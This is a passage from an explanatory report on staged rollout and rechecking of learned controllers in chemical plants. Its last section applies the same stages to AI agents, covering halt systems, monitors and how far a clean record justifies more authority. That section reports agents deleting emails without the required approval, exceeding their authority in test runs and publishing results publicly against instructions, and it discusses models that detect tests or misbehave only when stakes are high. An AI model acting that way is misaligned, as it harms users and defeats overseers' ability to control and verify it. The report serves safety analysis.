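These are good reasons to give operators better tools, but the participants had the tools while they worked, and a simulator session cannot show how a year of relying on them affects the same person. The effect on knowledge can also be positive. Operators at Yokkaichi and Big West learned new ways of running their columns from the controllers. They already knew how to run the columns by hand, which made the controllers' moves easier to learn from.

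### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. On the Yokkaichi column, one hour in an eight-hour shift would give operators an eighth of their former manual practice. It would also reduce the steam saving by about an eighth, from 40% to about 35%.

One manual shift a month costs much less and may be enough to check the incumbent control, but it gives operators little practice. If five crews take turns, each gets one only every five months. The plant should record manual hours for each person, because a total for the column doesn't show whether an operator has had none.

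Supervisors will schedule manual running for calm periods, so operators also need simulator drills for upsets. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Companies that train a controller in simulation could adapt the same simulator for operators. They should add faults that the simulator lacks, since operators are there partly to deal with situations that the controller's developers did not foresee. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but operators can practise diagnosing one that only the trainer knows about.

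*What should I do now?* reports an experiment in which 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In a second experiment, 45 people attended three short teamwork sessions during their normal jobs and used the skills more afterwards. Both groups were small, and trainees may benefit more than veterans. According to the paper, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping, so a plant that adopts a learned controller has to set its own.

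Better displays can help operators keep track of the plant between drills. For the fouled reactor, the screen could show that the jacket is 1.6 degrees below its base value and 0.4 degrees from the clamp, which it will reach in four days at the present rate. The operator can then call for cleaning before the reactor warms. The display needs only the controller's past moves and its limits, so it works even for a neural network that produces no forecast.

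Showing what the controller will do next is harder. The screen can display MPC's planned moves, but many learned policies calculate only the next move. Engineers could run the policy in a simulator to predict later moves, though the display would then be only as accurate as the simulator. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that displays of the automation's activity helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but the result did not replicate with automation that carried out procedures. A plant should therefore test whether such a display helps its operators take over.

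Fewer alarms may help more than an extra screen. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 people who saw every alarm with 23 whose system filtered out the less important ones, as part of a larger experiment on the simulated formaldehyde plant. Most participants were chemical engineering students. In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups made errors about equally often. In a third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the group with filtered alarms was significantly less likely to let the reactor overheat.

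None of these remedies has a long record with learned controllers. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. For now, a plant can best test its remedy with unannounced drills, repeated often enough to show whether operators are getting slower.

### How much time a takeover needs

The move limit on the reactor's jacket assumed a response time of 10 minutes. For a response time of $T$ minutes, it becomes

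$$r \le \frac{3.5}{1.75\,T}$$

| Operator's situation | Response time | Fastest safe jacket movement |
|---|---|---|
| Already following the reactor | 10 minutes | 0.20 degrees a minute |
| Needs another 15 minutes to learn the plant's state | 25 minutes | 0.08 degrees a minute |
| Already following three reactors, and reaches this one last | 30 minutes | 0.07 degrees a minute |

If learned controllers work well, a manager may ask one operator to watch three reactors instead of one. This is reasonable unless the controllers fail together, as they could if they share a computer or a network. If each reactor then needs 10 minutes of the operator's attention, the third won't be under control for half an hour. The plant should base its staffing on how many reactors could need manual control at once, rather than on how busy operators are on a normal day.

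Some processes change too fast for an operator to respond in time. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. Where stopping is costly but the process is slower, an automatic fallback such as the reactor's PI controller can hold it steady while the operator works out what has happened.

Where the fallback is a person, engineers should set the controller's limits using the slowest response time in recent drills, including drills with newer operators. If that time increases, the plant can train the operators, add staff or tighten the move limit. It should tighten the limit first, because training and hiring take longer.

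## Rechecking a controller after retraining or plant changes

A staged rollout tests one version of a controller on a plant in a particular condition. If engineers retrain the controller or the plant changes, some of the evidence from the rollout no longer holds, and they have to decide which tests to repeat.

### What can make earlier evidence invalid

Retraining replaces a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. Even with the same data, training from a different random starting point can produce a network that has the same average score but responds differently to a rare upset. New training data can add to these differences, especially if it lacks something the old data contained, such as a winter start-up.

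Changing the controller's objective can have a larger effect. If managers raise the price of steam in the reward, the reward more strongly favors running a distillation column close to its purity limit. A clean record at the old price is then weak evidence that the product will stay within specification at the new price.

Plant changes can affect a learned controller even when its weights stay the same. A replacement purity analyser may read slightly higher than the old one. Retuning a lower-level loop changes how quickly the plant carries out the controller's moves. Suppose the controller sets a reactor's jacket temperature every three minutes, and the jacket loop has a time constant of half a minute. The loop completes over 99% of each move before the next one arrives. If an engineer slows the loop to a time constant of two minutes, it completes only 78%, and the controller starts reacting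 to its own unfinished moves.

Plant changes can also make the controller's limits wrong. The reactor's limits are based on a one-degree change in jacket temperature moving the reactor temperature by at most 1.75 degrees. A new feedstock, or a fresh and more active catalyst, might raise this to 2.5 degrees. The clamp should then shrink from 2 degrees to $3.5/2.5 = 1.4$ degrees, and the move limit from 0.2 to 0.14 degrees a minute. As the catalyst ages, the reactor usually responds less, so the controller needs larger moves and may reach its clamp.

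*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* adds new equipment and new energy tariffs to the list. After such changes, engineers may have to revise the simulator and retrain the controller, which generally includes searching again for good training settings.

Using a controller at a second site is also a change. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example from drug manufacturing. A company's AI tool rated the risk of production incidents, and quality staff approved each rating. The tool had been trained at a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, it rated every incident low or medium because the reports lacked words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible, and the error became clear only when a review compared several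 months of ratings by site. The company now requires an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site where it has not been trained.

### Frozen controllers, periodic retraining and online learning

A frozen controller keeps the same weights until engineers replace them, which makes faults easier to reproduce. But the plant keeps changing, so engineers have to check whether the controller's inputs still resemble its training data. The normal range used for this check must stay fixed, because if the software recalculates it from recent data every month, a slowly fouling heat exchanger will always look normal.

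With periodic retraining, engineers replace the frozen version at regular intervals. Each new version suits recent conditions better but starts without an operating record of its own. If they retrain every 30 days, no version runs for more than 720 hours. By the calculation used for the butadiene column, 720 hours without a takeover still gives a 95% upper bound on the takeover rate of one per 240 hours. If engineers retrain only when performance falls or the plant changes, each version can build a longer record.

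With continuous online learning, engineers cannot test in advance the exact version that will act tomorrow. Lippi derives a limit on how fast such a controller may learn. For a single weight, let $\gamma$ be the learning rate and $L$ the curvature of the loss that the training reduces. Each update multiplies the weight's remaining error by $1-\gamma L$, so the error shrinks only if

$$0 < \gamma < \frac{2}{L}$$

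If $L$ is 4, a rate of 0.25 removes the error in one update, while a rate of 0.6 reverses the error's sign and makes it 1.4 times as large with each update. Lippi's proof also assumes that the process settles much faster than the weights change and is stable under any fixed weights, both of which are hard to establish for a chemical plant.

Learning too slowly can also make control worse. In Lippi's simulated joint, a slow learner had an average tracking error of 0.71, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, though results varied widely between runs. A network that learns only from the latest measurement can lose the ability to handle conditions that have not occurred recently.

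A plant can get much of the benefit of online learning by training a copy of the controller in the background and occasionally testing a frozen snapshot as a possible update. Engineers should compare each snapshot with the last version they approved. If they compare it only with the previous snapshot, many small changes can add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

### Better on average, worse in one region

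A retrained controller can improve on average but become dangerous in a rare condition. The table gives invented temperature errors for two versions of the reactor's controller.

| Condition | Share of hours | Old version's average error | New version's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady feed | 95% | 0.40 °C | 0.30 °C |
| Feed change | 5% | 0.80 °C | 2.00 °C |
| All hours | 100% | 0.42 °C | 0.385 °C |

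The new version's overall error is 8% lower, but a typical error during a feed change could push the reactor above its 96.5 °C warning limit. Training usually reduces the average error over all the data, and the same weights serve every condition. An adjustment that helps slightly in thousands of calm hours can therefore lower the average even if it makes the controller much worse in a few disturbed ones.

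The remedy is to set a separate requirement for each condition. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, takes this approach in *Annex 22*, its draft on AI in drug manufacturing. The draft divides the model's inputs into subgroups, which may have different acceptance criteria, and requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Engineers would naturally compare an update with the old version, but they should allow for chance. If two versions are equally good in 20 conditions, the new one will probably look slightly worse in about ten of them. Setting a tolerance for each condition before the test avoids rejecting good updates for this reason.

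### Learning from the old version's records

Records from the old version are convenient for retraining, but they have the same weakness as a shadow-mode log, with the old version as the incumbent. Suppose the old version is the good tank controller, which sets the outflow to $L - 4$. Substituting this into the tank's equation gives

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + q_t - (L_t - 4) = 4 + q_t$$

The records therefore fit a model in which the next level depends only on the inflow. A controller that floods the real tank could pass a test in a simulator built from that model, as it could with the first incumbent's log.

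Good control also leaves little variation to learn from, which Lippi calls the "identifiability trap". Correcting the bias caused by feedback does not add variation. Lippi used a method designed to remove that bias to fit a network to small movements of the simulated joint, then froze the network and commanded larger movements. The tracking error was 0.21, about the same as for the conventional controller alone. The small movements again contained almost no trace of the joint's nonlinear stiffness.

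Engineers can make the data more informative by making small probing moves and by adding records from the original plant tests and from shifts run by the incumbent control. They should check that the older records still match the plant, since a network trained on data from before a sensor change may learn a relationship that no longer exists.

### An update, step by step

Suppose engineers have retrained the reactor's controller for a new feedstock and plan to replace version 7 with version 8. They first freeze version 8 and record everything that affects its output, including the weights, program, training data, objective, sensors and limits. They also record the numbers that scale each measurement before it reaches the network, which are easy to overlook. If version 7 subtracts an average of 95 °C from the temperature and version 8 subtracts 96 °C, installing the new weights with the old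 scaling makes the reactor look one degree too hot.

Next, the engineers replay past upsets from the records and in a simulator updated for the new feedstock. Some of these upsets should be ones the developers haven't seen. Annex 22 similarly requires companies to keep test data out of training and record how many times they use it. If a team has adjusted a controller ten times to handle the same upset, its success is weak evidence that it will handle a different one.

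The engineers then write down where they expect the two versions to act differently, and compare their actions in each operating region. Version 8 should act differently on the new feedstock and much the same on the old one. If it also requests a much colder jacket during start-up, the engineers need to find out why before they continue.

Version 8 then runs in shadow mode beside version 7. This shadow run needs to include both feedstocks. Version 7 is not approved for the new feedstock, so the PI controller runs the reactor during that part of the run.

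When version 8 first acts on the old feedstock, the engineers can confine it to a narrow band around version 7's action:

$$u_t = a_t^{(7)} + \min\left(\max\left(a_t^{(8)} - a_t^{(7)}, -m\right), m\right)$$

If $m$ is 0.5 degrees, version 7 outputs 79.0 °C, and version 8 outputs 80.2 °C, then the jacket gets 79.5 °C. The usual clamp and move limit still apply. Version 7 is a poor reference on the new feedstock, so a fixed band around a suitable base temperature is safer there.

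The engineers then widen the band in steps, checking whether any swings grow as they do. They can move faster than in the first rollout in regions where the two versions act almost alike, but regions with large differences deserve the same scrutiny as a first promotion.

Engineers should keep version 7 installed, and its inputs up to date, until version 8 has handled the main operating conditions. Version 7 is a useful fallback only while it still suits the plant. If the engineers have also replaced a sensor and version 7 would misread the new one, the fallback has to be the PI controller. They should test switching back to either controller before version 8 first acts on the plant.

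### Which stages to repeat

Repeating every stage after every change would discourage useful updates and waste operators' time. The table lists a recommended starting point for each kind of change.

| Change | Where to restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New computer, same weights | Replay, then a short shadow run | The outputs should match; timing and connections may not |
| New weights or training data | Replay and simulation, then all later steps of the update | Behaviour may have changed in any region |
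| Changed objective | The same, with a period in advisory mode | Operators may know unwritten limits that the old objective never tested |
| Additional variable to control | The beginning of a full rollout | No earlier version has moved that variable |
| Replaced sensor | Shadow mode | Live data can reveal an offset or a delay |
| Retuned lower loop | Simulation, then closed loop with tight limits | Shadow mode cannot show how the controller handles the new response |
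| Catalyst ageing | No repeat within the tested range; beyond it, new limits and a tight closed-loop trial | The change is gradual, so monitoring can follow it |
| New feedstock | Simulation and shadow mode on that feedstock | Evidence from the old feedstock still applies to the old feedstock |

Small changes can interact, so a plant that replaces a sensor and retunes a loop during the same shutdown should follow the stricter row.

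### A test of upgrade checks on a simulated robot

*Governed Capability Evolution* tested a similar procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each new version of a skill has to pass four checks: the rest of the system can still call it, existing safety rules cover everything it may do, its behaviour has not become less stable, and the system can still recover if it fails. The version then goes through isolated tests, shadow mode and controlled activation, followed by monitoring and, if necessary, rollback to the old version.

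The recovery check is particularly relevant to plants. In the paper's example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. Each movement is within the force limit, but rollback depended on the skipped check. Similarly, a retrained reactor controller could stay within its clamp but run so close to a limit that the PI controller no longer has room to recover.

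The initial checks accepted all 18 harmless upgrades and stopped 18 of 24 faulty ones. The paper reports that later stages caught the other six, whose faults were deliberately borderline. Shadow mode detected 40% of the faults found before activation. These faults, which isolated tests had missed, included the unstable retries and about 17 cases per experiment in which the new version's actions had drifted towards the limits of the safety rules.

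When the system installed every new version immediately, an average of 60% of activated upgrades led to unsafe behaviour in the sixth and last round. With the full procedure, none did. Task success was 67.4% with the procedure, 72.9% with immediate installation and 65.5% without any upgrades. The procedure clearly made upgrading safer in this test, but its gain in task success of 1.9 percentage points over never upgrading could easily be due to chance.

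Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts (79.8% in the abstract and 79.6% in the results table). Some of the failures may have occurred because the tests introduced sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar conditions after activation, and returning to the old version does not remove these. A plant should therefore have a simpler fallback in case the old version fails too.

The test conditions favoured the procedure. The researchers planted the faults and designed them to violate the four checks. Even the "live" data came from a simulator, which can restore a robot's earlier state instantly, whereas a hot reactor does not cool instantly when its software is changed. Loosening the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty upgrades that the initial checks stopped from 75% to 37.5%, although unsafe activations stayed at zero. In another experiment, the procedure stopped every faulty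 upgrade but apparently also rejected 54–64% of the harmless ones. The paper calls this figure a false-accept rate, but its explanation fits false rejections.

### Rules for changes

Only some of the official rules for changing AI systems apply to process plants.

| Rule | Process plants covered | Treatment of planned updates |
|---|---|---|
| US management of change | Plants with enough hazardous material | Review before each change, except a replacement in kind |
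| EU AI Act | Plants using high-risk AI, including safety components in listed infrastructure | Planned changes to a learning system can be part of its original assessment |
| Draft Annex 22 | Drug manufacturing | Evaluation of each change; no learning during critical use |
| US FDA change plans | None; they cover medical devices | Approval in advance for specified changes |

The American rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from the workplace safety regulator OSHA, is the most directly relevant to chemical plants. It covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, or generally with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It would cover a large butadiene unit in the United States, but would usually exempt a heating network like Darmstadt's if the network burned the gas only as fuel for the site.

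Before changing the process's technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, its duration and who must authorise it. Affected operators need training before the changed process starts up. A US Environmental Protection Agency rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*, has the same five considerations.

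OSHA (2006) confirmed that employers need no management-of-change review for a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The rule does not mention neural networks, but a retrained controller is hard to justify as a replacement in kind, even if it has the same inputs, outputs and limits as the previous version, because its responses have changed and the review needs to examine them. The exemption is much easier to justify when identical weights are moved to an equivalent computer.

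The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components used in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on this list. A waterworks controller that only saves energy and operates behind independent protection may fall outside the category.

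The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Minutes of a June 2026 European Medicines Agency meeting include a plan to analyse the final adopted text (EMA, 2026). Affected plants should check that text for the date that applies to them.

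Annex 22 is stricter about what counts as a change. A drug manufacturer would have to evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and justify a decision not to retest. The draft says that models that keep learning after deployment should not be used in critical applications. The annex was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and EMA's June minutes give early 2027 as its publication date. The restriction on adaptive models may change, since EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* describes the agency as still considering the responses to its consultation.

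The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a useful model for routine retraining. A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

A process plant could approve a similar plan internally, for instance one that allows retraining on new data as long as the sensors, objective and limits stay the same. Each version would still have to pass the replay, the regional comparison, the shadow run and the tight closed-loop trial. The managers would not have to debate the method every time, but they would fully review any version that failed a test and any change outside the plan.

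## What carries over to general AI agents

A general AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Like a learned controller, it can start with little authority and get more if its results are good. The same stages can easily be used for agents, but the evidence from them is less useful, because much of its value depends on features of process plants that most agents' work lacks.

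Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle complaints and refunds.

| Plant stage | Agent stage | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and advisory modes | Proposals only | The agent drafts replies, which staff compare with their own or use as advice |
| Operator-approved setpoints | Approval of each action | The agent sends a reply or refund after a member of staff accepts it |
| Closed loop, tight limits | Free action within set permissions | The agent gives refunds of up to €50 by itself and cannot open other accounts |
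| Closed loop, wider limits | Wider permissions | The agent also gives larger refunds, changes orders and writes to suppliers |

Drafts that nobody sends don't show how customers would respond, just as a shadow run doesn't show how the plant would respond to the controller. Drafts that staff read can strongly influence their decisions. In *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to do a statistical analysis with a coding agent that favoured a randomly chosen option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, so an agent that only gives advice may already determine many decisions.

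### A language model above a distillation column

An agent that supervises a plant has most of the advantages of a learned controller, so it is a good first test of the comparison. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) lets the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose the two purity setpoints of a simulated column. The top product should be 99% lighter component and the bottom product only 1%. Every five minutes, the model receives the compositions, flows and feed conditions, then proposes two setpoints and gives a reason. An MPC system adjusts the flows, so the language model doesn't control the valves directly.

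Rosenthal compared four arrangements: PID control with fixed setpoints, the MPC system with fixed setpoints, the agent above the MPC system, and the same agent behind a checking gate. The gate copies the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed setpoints. If the copy breaks any of nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last setpoints it accepted.

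Without the gate, the agent's accumulated purity error was 64% lower than that of MPC alone (at the 95th percentile of runs) when the column started off specification and had to reach it. When the column started on specification and the feed changed, the agent's error was about ten times as large as MPC's. MPC relied on a linear model that becomes inaccurate far from normal operation, where choosing new setpoints can help. After an ordinary feed change, the best choice was to leave the setpoints alone, but the agent often changed them.

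The evidence for the favourable result is weaker than the evidence for the unfavourable one. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs at the first task failed, so the score may mostly reflect the easier cases. Rosenthal also did not test a nonlinear MPC system, which might have done better than the linear one. With a second language model, only 33 of 800 runs at the first task finished. That model was also worse than MPC at handling disturbances, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

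The most instructive failure came after a 20% rise in feed, when the agent mistook the disturbed composition for a new target in six of ten runs at one operating point. It moved the setpoint towards the current composition, the column drifted further, and the agent moved the setpoint again. In one run without the gate, the lighter component in the bottom product reached 69%.

The gate accepted the early steps of this drift because no single setpoint broke a limit within 30 minutes. It blocked later steps and cut the median error from 6.4 to 0.49. But it fell back to the last accepted setpoint, which had already drifted. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour. Engineers create the same problem when they reset a clamp's base value to the current setpoint at every shift.

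Rosenthal then added one clarifying sentence to the agent's instructions. The drift disappeared in all ten runs, and the median error fell to 0.13. For this fault, a clearer instruction worked better than the gate, but someone had to find the fault before they could write the instruction.

The gate also had a design fault. The 99% purity target was exactly at one of the safety limits, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. This caused 534 of the gate's 590 blocks in the main test. At one operating point, the gate rejected the correct setpoints at the start of all 50 runs, which ended the runs. At the normal operating point, it blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios and kept the original specification instead. Those runs had low errors, but the agent contributed almost nothing to them. An engineer who looked only at the errors could easily credit the agent with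 results that came from the gate.

The gate's forecasts were also unusually good because it used a copy of the simulation that served as the plant. A model of a real column would contain errors. Rosenthal recommends leaving ordinary regulation to MPC and using a gated agent only when the column needs new targets, but has not yet tested that combination.

### Actions that have no size

The agent at the column could change only two numbers, and the gate could calculate their effects. The shop can limit refunds in a similar way. A cap of €50 per refund works like a move limit, but 200 refunds at the cap in one day would cost €10,000. The shop therefore needs a daily cap too, just as a plant needs a clamp to stop a slow drift.

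Most of an agent's actions have no comparable size. An email's length, for example, doesn't indicate its effect, since one line can cancel a supplier's contract. The shop cannot send a tenth of the email first to see how the supplier responds, and it has no equivalent of the process gain to predict the response. Instead, it has to limit the kinds of action by controlling which accounts, files and commands the agent can use. This is much more work than setting limits on two valves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes isolating an agent's tools in this way as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability.

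These limits need to be outside the agent, as a clamp is outside a learned policy. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction to the agent failed as a limit. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent began deleting messages without waiting, apparently because the instruction was lost when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

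Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions regardless of what the agent remembered. Yue's case is one anecdote, but SmarterArticles also cites an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary work could be quite different, since it depends on how often agents have a reason to overstep.

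Software also has some counterparts to a plant's interlocks. A bank can refuse payments above a limit, and a company can keep backups that the agent has no permission to change. But an interlock works because a sensor can measure the dangerous pressure, and no sensor measures whether an email will mislead a customer. Developers often use another AI model to judge such actions. That model is closer to a safety filter trained on data than to a relief valve, and it can misjudge the email.

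### Halting and undoing

The nearest equivalents of fallback are halting the agent and undoing its work. Yue couldn't halt OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to her computer. A fallback drill on the test inbox might have exposed this problem.

OpenAI built a central halt system for the models running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself goes down, much as a plant's control system takes over when a learned controller's heartbeat signal stops.

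The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Suppose that takes another 105 seconds, and a company could tolerate losing 70 customer records. The agent should then delete no more than $70/140 = 0.5$ records a second. This is the same calculation as for the reactor's move limit. It works well for harms that accumulate steadily, but not if the first action does all the damage.

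Halting can also leave a job half done. If an agent has switched off a shop's old payment system but not yet started the new one, halting the agent leaves the shop unable to take payments. In a plant, the PI controller can usually take over at whatever temperature the process has reached, but a person taking over from an agent may first have to understand thousands of lines of code that no one has read. If people never did the work, there is no earlier method to return to.

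Engineers can often restore old code or a deleted file, but they cannot undo a disclosure once people have read it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

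### Long tasks and recognisable tests

On other long tasks, the same model had taken steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved. This resembles the drifting setpoints at Rosenthal's column. A plant engineer can set safe temperature limits and check whether a drift is approaching them, but an agent's task may have no such limits, so a monitor has to assess what the whole series of actions is likely to achieve. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user.

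A further weakness of agent tests is that the agent may be able to detect that it is being tested. A valve controller responds to temperatures and flows, so it behaves the same way in a trial as in normal service if those readings are the same. A language model reads text, which may contain clues that the work is a test, such as an invented company name or an inbox with only 20 messages. A model that detects such clues could behave more cautiously in the test than it would in service. In that case, more tests of the same kind would not make the record more reliable.

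A model is less likely to recognise a test when the test is built from real work. Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it through them again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so this test was less exact than replaying a sensor fault through a frozen controller.

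### How developers widen authority

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model runs in a closed environment. Staff use adds close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse.

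These stages mainly widen the group of people who can use the model, while a plant's stages widen what the controller may do. A model used by staff may have access to the company's own code and computers, which is more authority than most customers could give it. A company therefore has to limit permissions within each stage and decide when to start the next one.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, have often given it more authority themselves. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, new users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had probably moved from approving each action to supervising the work, a step that would need several signatures in a plant.

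Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users who did receive permission requests approved 97% of them. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic also showed a dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

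The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users would. Still, they caught so few that there is reason to doubt that approving each command is a safer stage than acting within an automated check.

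Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for many customers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. This fallback depends on the same kind of human review that did badly in the experiment, although a series of blocks may make users pay more attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands. Some of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but asking people to approve plans looks like a better use of their attention.

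Several people have proposed scales for an agent's autonomy. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) asks how much autonomy an agent should have for a given task and what verification would justify it. He recommends low autonomy where people want to limit risk and keep work reversible, and higher autonomy for well-specified work. He also argues that a single scale cannot describe both how independently one agent works and how well someone manages many agents at once.

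Setting the level by task makes sense because the same agent can be safe at sorting complaints and unsafe at paying suppliers. Plants similarly give a controller authority only in conditions where they have tested it. However, Osmani's proposal is a working guide for software engineers, and the levels have no agreed definition in terms of failure rates or possible damage.

### Whether a clean record justifies more authority

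The best argument for staged authority is that it finds faults while the harm they can do is still limited. OpenAI's usual tests had missed the long-running model's behaviour, which was found during limited use by staff. The company paused access, built new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with more monitoring. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks, though that is a short record. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have exposed more people to the same faults, which probably would not have been discovered if the model had stayed in the laboratory.

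The argument against relying on these stages is that good behaviour with little authority may reveal almost nothing about behaviour with more. A controller allowed to change a jacket's temperature by 3 degrees faces much the same problem as one allowed to change it by 2, whereas an agent that can only read a customer database never has to choose whether to delete it. A more capable agent might also have learned to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and behave well as long as misbehaving would gain it nothing.

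Suppose a company is 90% sure that an agent is sound. It then completes 300 small tasks without misbehaving, and an unsound agent would have had a chance $q$ of doing the same. The company's confidence should now be

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1q}$$

If an unsound agent misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks, $q$ is about 0.05 and confidence rises to 99.5%. If it misbehaves only when large sums are at stake, $q$ is 1 and confidence stays at 90%, however many small tasks it completes. The company could test it with large sums of pretend money, but this helps only if the agent can't tell the money is pretend.

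This is a strong objection to treating a clean record as proof, but a weaker one to the stages themselves. A €50 cap and a daily limit restrict the shop's losses even if the agent is unsound, as long as it cannot bypass them. The shop can therefore raise the cap when it can afford the larger loss, and use the agent's record to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk.

For a highly capable agent with broad access to a company's computers, the worst case is much harder to calculate, because the agent may find a route that the engineers who set its permissions overlooked. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before frontier reinforcement learning training continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because more capable models bring new kinds of complexity that make the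 rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Until developers can make such arguments well, a good record under narrow permissions is a weak reason to give the agent access to anything the company cannot risk losing.
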